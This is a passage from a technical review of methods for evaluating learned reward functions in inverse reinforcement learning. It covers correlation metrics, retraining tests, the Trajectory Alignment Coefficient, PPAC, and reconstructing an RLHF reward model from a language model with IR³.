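A log-likelihood of −1.90 means that the model typically gave the real move a probability of 15%, and −1.29 means 28%. The original PEMIRL code had the best likelihood of the reward-learning methods, but its reward was unreliable for training new agents. The standard deviation over three seeds was 24 percentage points, and with one seed the agent did about as well as random moves. The high likelihood is probably weak evidence about the reward, because this code also trains its policy to copy the demonstrations directly. A model that only copied scored −1.26, and a network with no reward that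 was also given the earlier moves of the voyage scored −0.82.

The policy trained jointly with the reward was also a misleading guide to the reward's quality. PEMIRL's policy reached only 4.2% of goals, fewer than random moves did, but new agents trained on its reward reached 59.2%.

MCE-IRL did best at route decoding. At their furthest point, its routes were 45.6 km from the real ones, or between six and seven cells. The equivalent distances were 947 km for AIRL and 1,030 km for PEMIRL, whose routes were 12 to 14 times too long. But MCE-IRL's routes never reached the destination. They followed the right corridor, and a measure of distance between routes hardly penalises failing to arrive.

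AIRL's reward therefore looks useless in one test and useful in another. This may be because the decoding calculation includes a bonus for randomness, worth up to log 7 ≈ 1.95 per step with seven actions, and the bonus stops when the vessel arrives. MCE-IRL learned its reward with this bonus in place, so the reward could compensate for it. AIRL learned its reward alongside an agent that had almost no such bonus. Alternatively, AIRL's reward may itself favour wandering, and the retrained agents may not yet have learned to exploit this. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

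Agents trained on MCE-IRL's reward did learn to exploit it. Their success rate rose to 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as they learned that they got more reward by loitering in high-reward cells than by arriving. This is the constant-offset problem again. Adding a constant c to every reward in a voyage can change MCE-IRL's policy, because the paper's calculation fixes the value of the destination at 0. An action that enters the destination therefore gains c once, while an action that stays out goes on gaining c at every later step. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues offer a proof that the policy can't change, but it relies on the mistaken claim that c raises the value of every action equally.

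The paper's own results contradict the proof. The nine vessel features are constant during a voyage, so they only add a constant to a weighted sum. Removing them should have made no difference, but it lowered MCE-IRL's log-likelihood from −1.76 to −1.90, the same as for random moves.

### Why likelihood and retraining can part ways

An identity that Tran and colleagues prove helps to explain the disagreement between likelihood and retraining. Suppose the expert follows the optimal entropy-regularised policy π\*, and let J be the expected true return including the randomness bonus, with a weight of 1. Any other policy π then falls short of the expert by an amount given by

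$$(1-\gamma)\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

Here d^π(s) is the discounted fraction of time π spends in state s, and the KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities. The loss depends on how π acts in the states π itself visits. Held-out likelihood also measures a divergence from the expert, but in the states the expert visits.

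The average voyage in the Arctic data takes 80 moves. An agent with a 1% chance of straying from the usual route at each move would stray at least once on 55% of such voyages. The likelihood test can't show what the agent would do after straying, because it starts every prediction from the real vessel's position.

Agreement between repeated runs can also be measured without a true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* reports high agreement in its highway task, at 0.83 to 0.88. But high agreement doesn't guarantee that a reward will train good agents. In the Arctic study, MCE-IRL's weights were almost identical in all three runs, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999, yet its reward trained the worst agents.

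### What GAIL's success implies

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues included GAIL as a control and describe its classifier-based reward as a surrogate. But a new agent trained on the frozen classifier reached 61.7% of goals (standard deviation 10.6 points), about the same as agents trained on the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards.

The similarity is less surprising once we write out the formulas. Let f be the classifier's raw output, so that the probability it gives to "real vessel" is D = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). GAIL's reward is then

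$$-\log(1-D) = \log\big(1 + e^{f}\big)$$

The main version of AIRL in this study uses f as the reward. GAIL's reward is an increasing function of f, although each method trains its own classifier. If GAIL's 61.7% doesn't show that GAIL found the captains' reward, AIRL's 59.1% doesn't show that AIRL did.

Success in retraining shows that a reward is a usable training signal, which may be enough if the aim is an agent that reaches port. But the study began from the need to pass on the expertise of ice navigators, and a count of goals reached contains very little information about ice. A reward for getting closer to the destination would probably train a successful agent too, and distance to the destination is one of the input features. Canonical AIRL's 80.9% has the same limitation. Its reward is clearly the best training signal of the group and may also be closer to what captains care about,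 but establishing that would require a different test, such as comparing how much ice the retrained agents and the real vessels pass through, especially in a season with unusual ice.

### Mazes and a simulated kitchen

In a simulator, researchers can report both correlation with the true reward and retraining results. Chen and colleagues did this for their method, LFIRL, and eight other methods. LFIRL first trains a diffusion policy, a model that gradually turns random noise into expert-like actions. This model estimates how the log-probability of an action changes as the action changes slightly. For an entropy-regularised expert, that slope determines the slope of the Q-function, so LFIRL can recover Q in each state up to an unknown offset b(s). It then decodes the reward from Q, much as IQ-Learn does.

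The slopes can't determine the offset. Changing the offset by b(s) adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the decoded reward, which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. LFIRL chooses the offset that keeps the squared rewards small and makes the value of absorbing states zero. Its correlation with the true reward therefore depends partly on how well this tie-breaking rule suits the rewards the benchmark's designers happened to write.

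The six tasks are three mazes, a robot arm with four kitchen jobs to complete (Franka Kitchen), a T-shaped block to push into position (Push-T) and a robot hand that turns a pen. The table gives the average correlations over all six and the results for Push-T. DIFO and DRAIL are relatives of GAIL built on diffusion models, ML-IRL is a maximum-likelihood method, and CLARE, ValueDICE and Offline ML-IRL learn from recorded data.

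| Method | Average Pearson | Average Spearman | Push-T Pearson | Push-T Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| ML-IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| ValueDICE | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| DRAIL | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| CLARE | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
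| Offline ML-IRL | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

IQ-Learn, which had a correlation of 0.99 on Hopper in its own paper, comes second to last here. Pearson and Spearman correlations also rank the methods differently. On Push-T, DIFO has the highest Pearson correlation and LFIRL the highest Spearman. CLARE's Pearson correlation of 0.51 is well below DIFO's, but their Spearman correlations are equal. On the medium maze, LFIRL has the highest Pearson correlation and DRAIL the highest Spearman, but each leads by only 0.02, which could easily be noise.

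A gap like CLARE's can arise when a learned reward puts the steps in roughly the right order but distorts the differences between them. Returns are sums of rewards, so this distortion can change behaviour. Suppose one path has true rewards of 2 and 2 and another has 0 and 3, with no discounting. The first path is better, by 4 to 3. If the learned reward is the square of the true one, the second path wins by 9 to 8, even though the rank correlation over the four steps is exactly 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.95.

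For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues also trained policies on the learned rewards. The two measures mostly agree on which method is best. LFIRL's reward had the highest Pearson correlation on all four of these tasks, and its policy was the best or close to it on most of them. However, the paper plots the other methods' policy scores over the course of training but gives only a final score for LFIRL, so it is unclear whether every baseline got a new policy trained from scratch on a frozen reward.

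LFIRL's own results on the mazes show no such agreement:

| Maze | Pearson | Spearman | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMaze (smallest) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | 31% |

The large maze has the highest Pearson correlation and the lowest success rate. The learned reward may be wrong at a few important steps, or the maze may be too hard for the training algorithm. A control trained on the true reward would help show which explanation is right. Either way, a correlation of about 0.84 went with near-perfect success in one maze and frequent failure in another, so the correlation can't be used to predict success.

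For Push-T and the pen task, Chen and colleagues collected equal numbers of good and bad episodes and checked how often each learned reward classified them correctly, instead of retraining policies. On Push-T, the reward learned by Offline ML-IRL classified 43% of episodes correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, although its Pearson correlation with the true reward over individual steps was 0.45. Small errors in the same direction can add up over an episode, while a correlation over steps treats each error separately.

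### The best return and the best rank correlation

Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a cleaner comparison on a smaller scale. They treat inverse reinforcement learning as two nested problems. The inner problem is to train a policy on the current reward, and the outer problem is to adjust the reward so that the trained policy gives the expert's actions a higher probability. Adjusting the reward exactly requires calculating how a slight change in it would affect the trained policy, which involves inverting a large matrix. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix, which they can estimate from sampled episodes.

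They tested a version that uses the full matrix, one that compresses it ("sketching"), and ML-IRL, which avoids the matrix by alternating small updates to the policy and the reward. They gave each method 24 hours to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward from scratch. The tasks were CartPole and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard control problem with continuous actions.

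| Task | Method | True return after retraining | Rank correlation of episode returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | ML-IRL | −25.4 | 0.908 |
| LQR | Full matrix | −36.8 | 0.953 |
| LQR | Sketching | −28.6 | 0.972 |
| CartPole | ML-IRL | 500 | 0.892 |
| CartPole | Full matrix | 500 | 0.901 |
| CartPole | Sketching | 500 | 0.870 |

On LQR, ML-IRL had the best return but the lowest rank correlation. The expert's return was −23.2, and the full-matrix reward's policy fell short of it by about six times as much as ML-IRL's policy did, even though the full-matrix reward had the higher correlation. ML-IRL was also best on likelihood this time, as its policy gave the expert's actions the highest probability.

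All three rewards were good, though. Random actions had a return of about −10,800, and each retrained policy closed more than 99.8% of the gap between that and the expert's return. A reward can have a high rank correlation because it separates terrible episodes from decent ones, even if it misses the small differences between these three policies. How far this applies depends on which episodes were used to compute the coefficient, which Sevriukov and colleagues don't specify.

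On CartPole, every policy achieved the maximum return of 500, so retraining could not distinguish the rewards. Their rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.90, lower than the correlation of exactly 1 that a constant reward of 1 per step would have across episodes of different lengths. That constant reward would also train a perfect policy. Likelihood varied more on this task, and the sketching method had the best likelihood but the lowest rank correlation.

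### Visited and unvisited states

Part of the disagreement disappears if the correlation is computed over the states that matter for the policy. Tran and colleagues report separate correlations for visited and unvisited states, so this can be checked. A task in their study is one agent with its own reward, such as one user of the recommender system. Its *on-support* states are those in its own data, and its *off-support* states are those that appear only in other tasks' data, so the off-support correlation doesn't cover states that no task visited.

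Their method, LowRank, assumes that every user's choices are a mixture of a few shared patterns. It learns the patterns from all users' data and a few mixing weights for each user, so one user's demonstrations can fill in states that another never reached. The table compares LowRank with GenPQR and IQ-Learn, which both fit each task separately. GenPQR estimates the policy by classification and then calculates a reward from it. All the values are off-support correlations, measured with eight tasks.

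| Environment | Decisions per task | LowRank | GenPQR | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 100 | 0.88 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Highway driving | 500 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Four-room gridworld | 100 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Four-room gridworld | 500 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Recommender system | 100 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Recommender system | 500 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With 100 decisions per driver, the single-task methods inferred highway rewards that were slightly negatively correlated with the true reward in states the driver had not visited. Another 400 decisions per driver mostly fixed this. The same increase barely helped in the recommender system, because users who keep choosing their favourite topics leave the same gaps in the data however long the researcher observes them.

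Tran and colleagues also tested whether missing coverage causes the errors. At selected states, they deleted data from the tasks that revealed most about one shared pattern. At matched states, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that pattern. The error along the targeted pattern grew steadily with the deletions, and grew more than at the matched states. Many visits to a state are therefore not enough if they come from tasks that reveal little about the pattern. For example, if only comedy fans have faced a particular choice, the data will reveal little about how drama fans would choose.

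In the recommender system, off-support correlation was consistent with behaviour. In the test that withheld users' favourite genres, GenPQR's return fell by 17.6 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of time spent in off-support states, about as much as IQ-Learn's. LowRank's return changed by an estimated +2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

This fits the bound in *Correlated Proxies*, but the result comes from one environment. Tran and colleagues did not run the return test in the other two, where plausible changes didn't move agents far enough into unvisited states and approximate planning would have added errors.

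### How much a few methods can show

These studies have far too little data to estimate how often two measures disagree, or how well one predicts the other. With three methods, two unrelated measures will give the same ranking one time in six by chance, and exactly opposite rankings just as often. Chen and colleagues compare nine methods, which is better but still a small sample. If correlation with the true reward had a correlation of 0.7 with policy score across nine methods, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.93.

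Leaving out a single method can also change the correlation considerably. Across the five Arctic rewards other than GAIL's, the rank correlation between likelihood and goals reached is 0.3. It rises to 0.8 without the reward from the original PEMIRL code.

Reporting several measures also gives each method more chances to rank first. If three equally good methods compete on three unrelated measures, each has a 70% chance of leading on at least one. A paper that introduces a method can then emphasise the measure on which that method did best. Naming the main measure before running the experiment would prevent this.

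Pooling results from different tasks doesn't solve the problem, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as in the quality of the learned reward, as LFIRL's results on the three mazes show. A better experiment would use many learned rewards of varying quality for one task, with several policies retrained on each and a control trained on the true reward. Chen and colleagues have already done part of this by varying three of LFIRL's settings, which gives seven versions of the method on each maze, or 21 learned rewards in all. Success on the smallest maze ranged from 57% to 98%. Measuring how well each learned reward correlates with the true one would show whether higher correlation goes with higher success on the same maze.

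## Scoring a reward against ranked behaviour: the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and PPAC

When the expert is a person, nobody has a true reward to compare with the learned one. Researchers can still test a candidate reward by training a policy on it, but each candidate needs a new policy, and a failure may come from the optimiser rather than the reward. Two recent measures, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and PPAC, need neither a true reward nor retraining. They check whether returns under the candidate reward put behaviour in the same order as an existing ranking from worse to better.

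### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of episodes, or pairs of probability distributions over episodes, and picks the better of each pair or calls it a tie. The candidate reward orders the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b:

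$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in opposite orders, X₀ the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means full disagreement.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A gamble with a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

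Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in endless tasks, rescaling the reward or adding a constant leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged, but only if the two sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. In the two-state example, comparing episodes that start in different states lowers the coefficient between rewards A and C from 1 to 0.41.

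The coefficient can also compare a learned reward with a known true one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used it this way on pandemic, glucose and driving tasks, with 500 episodes that shared a starting state.

### What the user studies found

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small gridworld, where an agent must find food and water. Participants saw 12 ranked episodes. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they did so 93% of the time and reported a lower mental workload.

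In 11 of the 12 pairs, the choice was easier because policies trained on the worse reward had an average return below 2, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The ranking also came from the task's own score, so it contained no human error. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people reject very bad rewards, but provides little evidence about whether it helps them choose between two good ones.

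*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up with a harder task, in which 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the participant had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With five or six people per group, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

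They also trained reward networks to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. For Hopper, they converted human ratings from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) into thousands of comparisons. The resulting policies had an average true return of 1,011, about what a robot would get by standing still, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward. The raters may have valued something other than the simulator's reward, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

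The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In the food-and-water gridworld, scores from 12 episodes (66 pairs) had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 episodes, and using 25 episodes raised this to 0.93. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two rewards would train the better racing agent, as judged by a vision-language model. The coefficient's predictions were clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons.

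### How PPAC builds its own ranking

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that pairwise comparisons are too coarse. If every pair contains one good episode and one mediocre one, any reward that separates the two groups scores 1. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) adds levels of quality between good and mediocre.

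The data are N pairs of episodes with a preferred and a rejected episode in each, both from the same starting state. Wang and colleagues assume that one optimal expert produced all the preferred episodes and one worse policy produced all the rejected ones. The method has five steps:

1. Learn the expert's Q-function, Qᴱ, from the preferred episodes.
2. Train a policy π₁ to copy the rejected episodes.
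3. Improve this policy in stages by making actions with a high Qᴱ more likely: $$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q^{E}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$ A larger α makes each stage smaller.
4. Keep K policies, spaced about evenly by estimated value, and treat them as ranked from worst to best.
5. From each starting state, run every policy several times and rank the policies by average return under the candidate reward. Compute the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the one from step 4, then average over starting states.

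For ranks without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. Only the scoring in step 5 depends on the candidate reward, so the same policies and episodes can be used to score many rewards. The method still needs an environment to run the policies in.

### Results on DoorKey and HalfCheetah

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah and on ten versions of DoorKey, a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used 5 pairs of episodes and 5 policies for each version of DoorKey, and 50 pairs and 20 policies for HalfCheetah. The candidate rewards were the true reward, a shaped version of it, two versions with a bonus for an unrelated second goal, and an uninformative reward.

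The comparison covers PPAC, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, STARC, and two variants of PPAC. One variant gets its policies by adding noise to a copy of the expert, and the other by saving checkpoints during adversarial imitation learning. STARC has access to the true reward, and its distances are negated so that higher is better for every measure.

| Task | Candidate reward | STARC (negated) | TAC | Noisy copies | Checkpoints | PPAC |
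|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | True | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| DoorKey | Shaped | −1.32 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| DoorKey | Small bonus | −1.66 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| DoorKey | Large bonus | −1.73 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DoorKey | Constant | −1.60 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| HalfCheetah | True | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| HalfCheetah | Shaped | −0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
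| HalfCheetah | Small bonus | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah | Large bonus | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | −1.89 | −1.00 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

PPAC is the only measure that gives the true and shaped rewards equal scores and clearly separates the others on both tasks. STARC's poor result on the shaped reward must come from estimation error, as in the earlier Reacher test.

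The comparison is unfair to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. All the preferred episodes came from a fully trained policy and all the rejected ones from a single half-trained checkpoint, so every pair tested nearly the same thing. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking episodes that differ qualitatively. A ranking with several levels might also have separated the candidates.

The intended order also comes from how Wang and colleagues constructed the rewards. If the small bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, the reward containing it has zero regret even though it scores 0.64 on DoorKey.

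### Ranking policies instead of steps

A policy's expected return depends on the reward of each step and on how often the policy takes it. With μ_π(s, a) as the policy's occupancy measure, the difference in return between two policies is

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \big(\mu_{\pi_1}(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_2}(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a)$$

When a reward is used to compare two policies, an error in it cancels if both policies encounter it equally often, but even a small error matters if one policy encounters it much more often than the other. Correlation over steps ignores how often each policy encounters an error. It also penalises shaping, which doesn't change how policies rank from a given starting state.

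In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement for rewards learned from preferences. LEMUR is also the name of their method, and PbMORL and FPbRL are earlier methods. The second task is closing a drawer with a robot arm.

| Task | Method | Pearson correlation over steps | Kendall correlation of policy rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | LEMUR | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Hopper | PbMORL | 0.52 | 0.35 |
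| Hopper | FPbRL | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Drawer | LEMUR | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Drawer | PbMORL | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Drawer | FPbRL | 0.35 | −0.17 |

On the drawer task, PbMORL and FPbRL had almost the same correlation over steps, but the FPbRL reward ranked policies slightly backwards. On Hopper, FPbRL had a much lower step correlation than LEMUR but a slightly better policy ranking. These rankings can be unstable, though. Discounting the returns changed FPbRL's ranking score on the drawer task from −0.17 to +0.17, with a standard deviation over seeds just as large.

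### When the policies are in the wrong order

PPAC is only as reliable as the ranking it uses. Even with a perfect Qᴱ, an exact update in step 3 does not always improve the policy's true return from every state, contrary to what Wang and colleagues state. This is because Qᴱ gives the value of an action if the *expert* takes over afterwards, but the policy has to continue by itself.

Suppose an agent can take a safe road, which earns 5, or a mountain ledge, which earns 10 if it walks carefully and 0 if it doesn't. The expert takes the ledge and walks carefully. The copied policy takes the ledge 10% of the time, and when it does, it walks carefully only 1% of the time. The ledge is worth 10 to the expert, so each update makes the policy more likely to take it, even before the policy has learned to walk carefully. With no discounting and α = 5, the first five policies have true returns of 4.51,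 4.00, 4.35, 7.09 and 9.02.

PPAC assumes that these returns rise throughout, so the true reward scores only 0.7. A reward function that gives 1 for stepping onto the ledge, whatever happens next, scores a perfect 1. The true reward scored 0.98 and 0.99 in the experiments, so the problem was probably minor there. It could be larger on a new task, and without a true reward the researcher would have no direct way to tell.

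The estimate of Qᴱ is another weak point. PPAC computes it with SPOIL, an imitation method introduced in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025). SPOIL alternates between finding a Q-function that scores the expert's actions as far as possible above the learner's and moving the learner towards actions with high Q-values. Moulin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the resulting *policy* performs nearly as well as the expert, but they don't prove that the final Q-function is the expert's. Once the learner acts exactly like the expert, every Q-function scores the two equally, so the objective no longer favours the right one.

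An optimal expert shows only which actions are best, so the Q-function may also score all the others equally low. Step 3 then can't distinguish a harmless mistake from a disastrous one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates of Qᴱ undermine their guarantee, especially when data are limited.

Inverse reinforcement learning adds a risk of circularity. Moulin and colleagues show that IQ-Learn without its regularisation has the same objective as SPOIL. If a researcher used PPAC to score an IQ-Learn reward with the same demonstrations the reward was learned from, the reward and PPAC could contain the same error, which would raise the score.

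The assumption of one optimal expert is also hard to meet with human data. If the expert has a bad habit, the later policies learn it, and a candidate reward that favours the habit gains an advantage over the true reward. Real comparisons often place the same episode above one alternative and below another, so the episode belongs to neither group. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can use such data directly.

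### Errors away from the path

Because Qᴱ stays fixed, the policy after k exact updates is proportional to π₁(a|s) exp(kQᴱ(s, a)/α). All the policies therefore lie on one path from the rejected behaviour towards the expert's, and a larger K only divides that path more finely.

If none of these policies visits the place where a reward is wrong, their returns are the same as under the true reward, and so is the PPAC score. The Mirage reward in PointMaze would pass this test if no policy on the path reached the mirage, but a policy trained on that reward would fail. Wang and colleagues accept that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour the data covers.

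The score may not reveal a mirage even when a policy occasionally reaches it. Suppose five policies have true returns of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the worst of them reaches a mirage worth 1,000 in 1% of its episodes. Its average return rises by only 10, so the ranking stays the same and the score is still 1. If the mirage were valuable enough to make the worst policy look best, the score for K policies would be 1 − 6/(K + 1), as in the example with one wrong option among many. This gives 0 for 5 policies and 0.71 for 20.

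The random reward on HalfCheetah shows how little independent evidence a single path provides. A reward that varied at random from step to step would average out to a score near 0. The score of −0.93 suggests a fixed random function whose returns happened to decrease along the path. The negative of that function would be just as random and would score +0.93.

A low score doesn't prove that a reward is bad, either. Suppose five policies in the corridor move right with probability 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% in every cell. Their true returns rise in that order. Under the swapped reward, their returns from cell 1 are 4.95, 4.19, 4.69, 6.55 and 8.90. The Spearman correlation with the true returns is therefore 0.7, even though the optimal policy for the swapped reward is the expert's.

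### Constant offsets and episode length

Wang and colleagues also state that adding a constant to the reward leaves PPAC unchanged. This holds when all episodes have the same length, as in HalfCheetah, or never end. But step 5 adds up rewards only until the episode ends, so in other tasks the constant changes the total more in longer episodes.

In the earlier maze, where entering the goal earns +10, adding 2 to every reward reversed the ranking of successful episodes by total reward. If each policy on the path reaches the goal in fewer steps than the one before, the same change lowers the PPAC score from 1 to −1.

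The constant reward in DoorKey suggests the same effect. If all episodes had the same length, a constant reward would give every policy the same return, and the rank correlation would be undefined. The score of −0.94 implies that the constant was positive and the worse policies took longer to finish. Subtracting twice the constant from the reward would reverse every ranking and change the score to +0.94.

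Both scores would be reasonable, since only the negative constant encourages an agent to finish. Because the claimed invariance fails, PPAC can detect the offset error that correlation over steps misses. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient can also detect it if the ranked episodes differ in length.

Sensitivity to length can also hide a bad reward, as in the earlier Hopper example. If each policy on the path stays upright longer than the one before, a constant reward of +1 per step gets a perfect PPAC score.

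## Recovering the reward behind a language model: the IR³ experiments

Developers usually train a chatbot by first building a language model that can answer questions, then adjusting it towards answers that people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Someone who has only the finished chatbot can't see the reward model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward model, and tests the result with both correlation and retraining.

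### From two models to a reward

Here a prompt is the state and a whole answer is the action. Each episode lasts one step, so there are no transitions to model. The expert is the trained language model, π_E. The original model before RLHF, π₀, provides a second policy to learn from.

RLHF typically maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. The best policy for that objective is

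$$\pi_E(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this to express the reward in terms of the two policies:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose β is 1, and training raised one answer's probability from 5% to 20% and lowered another's from 20% to 10%. The log ratios are 1.39 and −0.69, so the reward model must have scored the first answer 2.08 higher than the second.

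Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can calculate these ratios directly. Beigi and colleagues assume that an auditor can only sample answers. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given answer is the right one is proportional to π_E/π₀, which equals exp(R/β)/Z(x). All five answers share the same Z(x), so it cancels. The network gives each answer a score R̂ and turns the scores into probabilities:

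$$P(i) = \frac{\exp \hat R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp \hat R(x,y_j)}$$

These probabilities are correct if R̂ equals R/β, so the scores can serve as a learned reward.

Unlike in GAIL and AIRL, both sets of answers stay fixed and no policy is trained alongside the reward, so the reward can't lose information about bad answers as a policy improves. But the reward is learned only from answers that these two models tend to give, so it may be wrong about others.

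### A separate constant for every prompt

The data can't determine the reward completely. Adding a constant f(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x multiplies the exponential in the first formula by exp(f(x)/β). It also multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, because Z(x) is a sum of the same terms. The two factors cancel, so π_E stays the same. The constant can be different for every prompt, and it cancels in the network's probabilities too. Beigi and colleagues prove that those probabilities determine everything else about the reward.

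This is the potential-shaping term Φ(s₀) again, with each prompt as a starting state. (*From r to Q* (2024) extends the equivalence to shaping within an answer, token by token.) Rafailov and colleagues point out that preference data don't determine this term either, since people only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons therefore has its own arbitrary constant for each prompt, even when an experimenter treats it as the true reward.

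These constants can ruin a correlation that pools answers from different prompts. Take two prompts with two answers each:

| Reward | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Pearson | Spearman | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | – | – | – |
| Learned, right order | 10, 11 | 0, 1 | −0.98 | −0.6 | 2 of 2 |
| Learned, reversed | 1, 0 | 11, 10 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0 of 2 |

The right-order reward differs from the true one only by a constant for each prompt (+10 and −10), so training on either gives exactly the same policy. With β = 1 and an original model that gives both answers equally often, the better answer's share rises to 73%. The reversed reward lowers that share to 27%, yet its correlation with the true reward is 0.98 because nearly all the variation is between prompts, as with random starting states.

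The distortion can also be milder. Suppose a learned reward is perfect within each prompt, but its per-prompt constants are unrelated to those of the true reward. If both sets of constants vary as much as the rewards for answers to a single prompt, the pooled correlation is 0.5.

The fix is to subtract each prompt's average from both rewards before computing the correlation. In the table, this changes the two Pearson correlations to 1 and −1. The fix requires at least two answers per prompt, and preferably many more.

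### Correlation with five reward models

Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five public reward models, producing five experts with known rewards. They then reconstructed each reward from about 50,000 sets of answers, using three random seeds. On average across the five, the learned reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.885 and a Spearman correlation of 0.865 with the true reward, and it ordered 85.8% of pairs correctly. The top 10% of answers under the two rewards overlapped by 91.1%.

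The paper doesn't say whether the correlations pool answers from different prompts. The constants can't affect the pairwise accuracy if each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, as is usual. For normally distributed rewards, the accuracy of 85.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90. This is close to the reported 0.885, so the constants probably didn't distort the correlation much.

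The overlap among the top 10% of answers is surprisingly high. If two rewards were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.885, they would have only about two thirds of their top 10% in common. Either the learned reward is most accurate for the best answers, or the rewards are far from normally distributed.

### Training a new model on the learned reward

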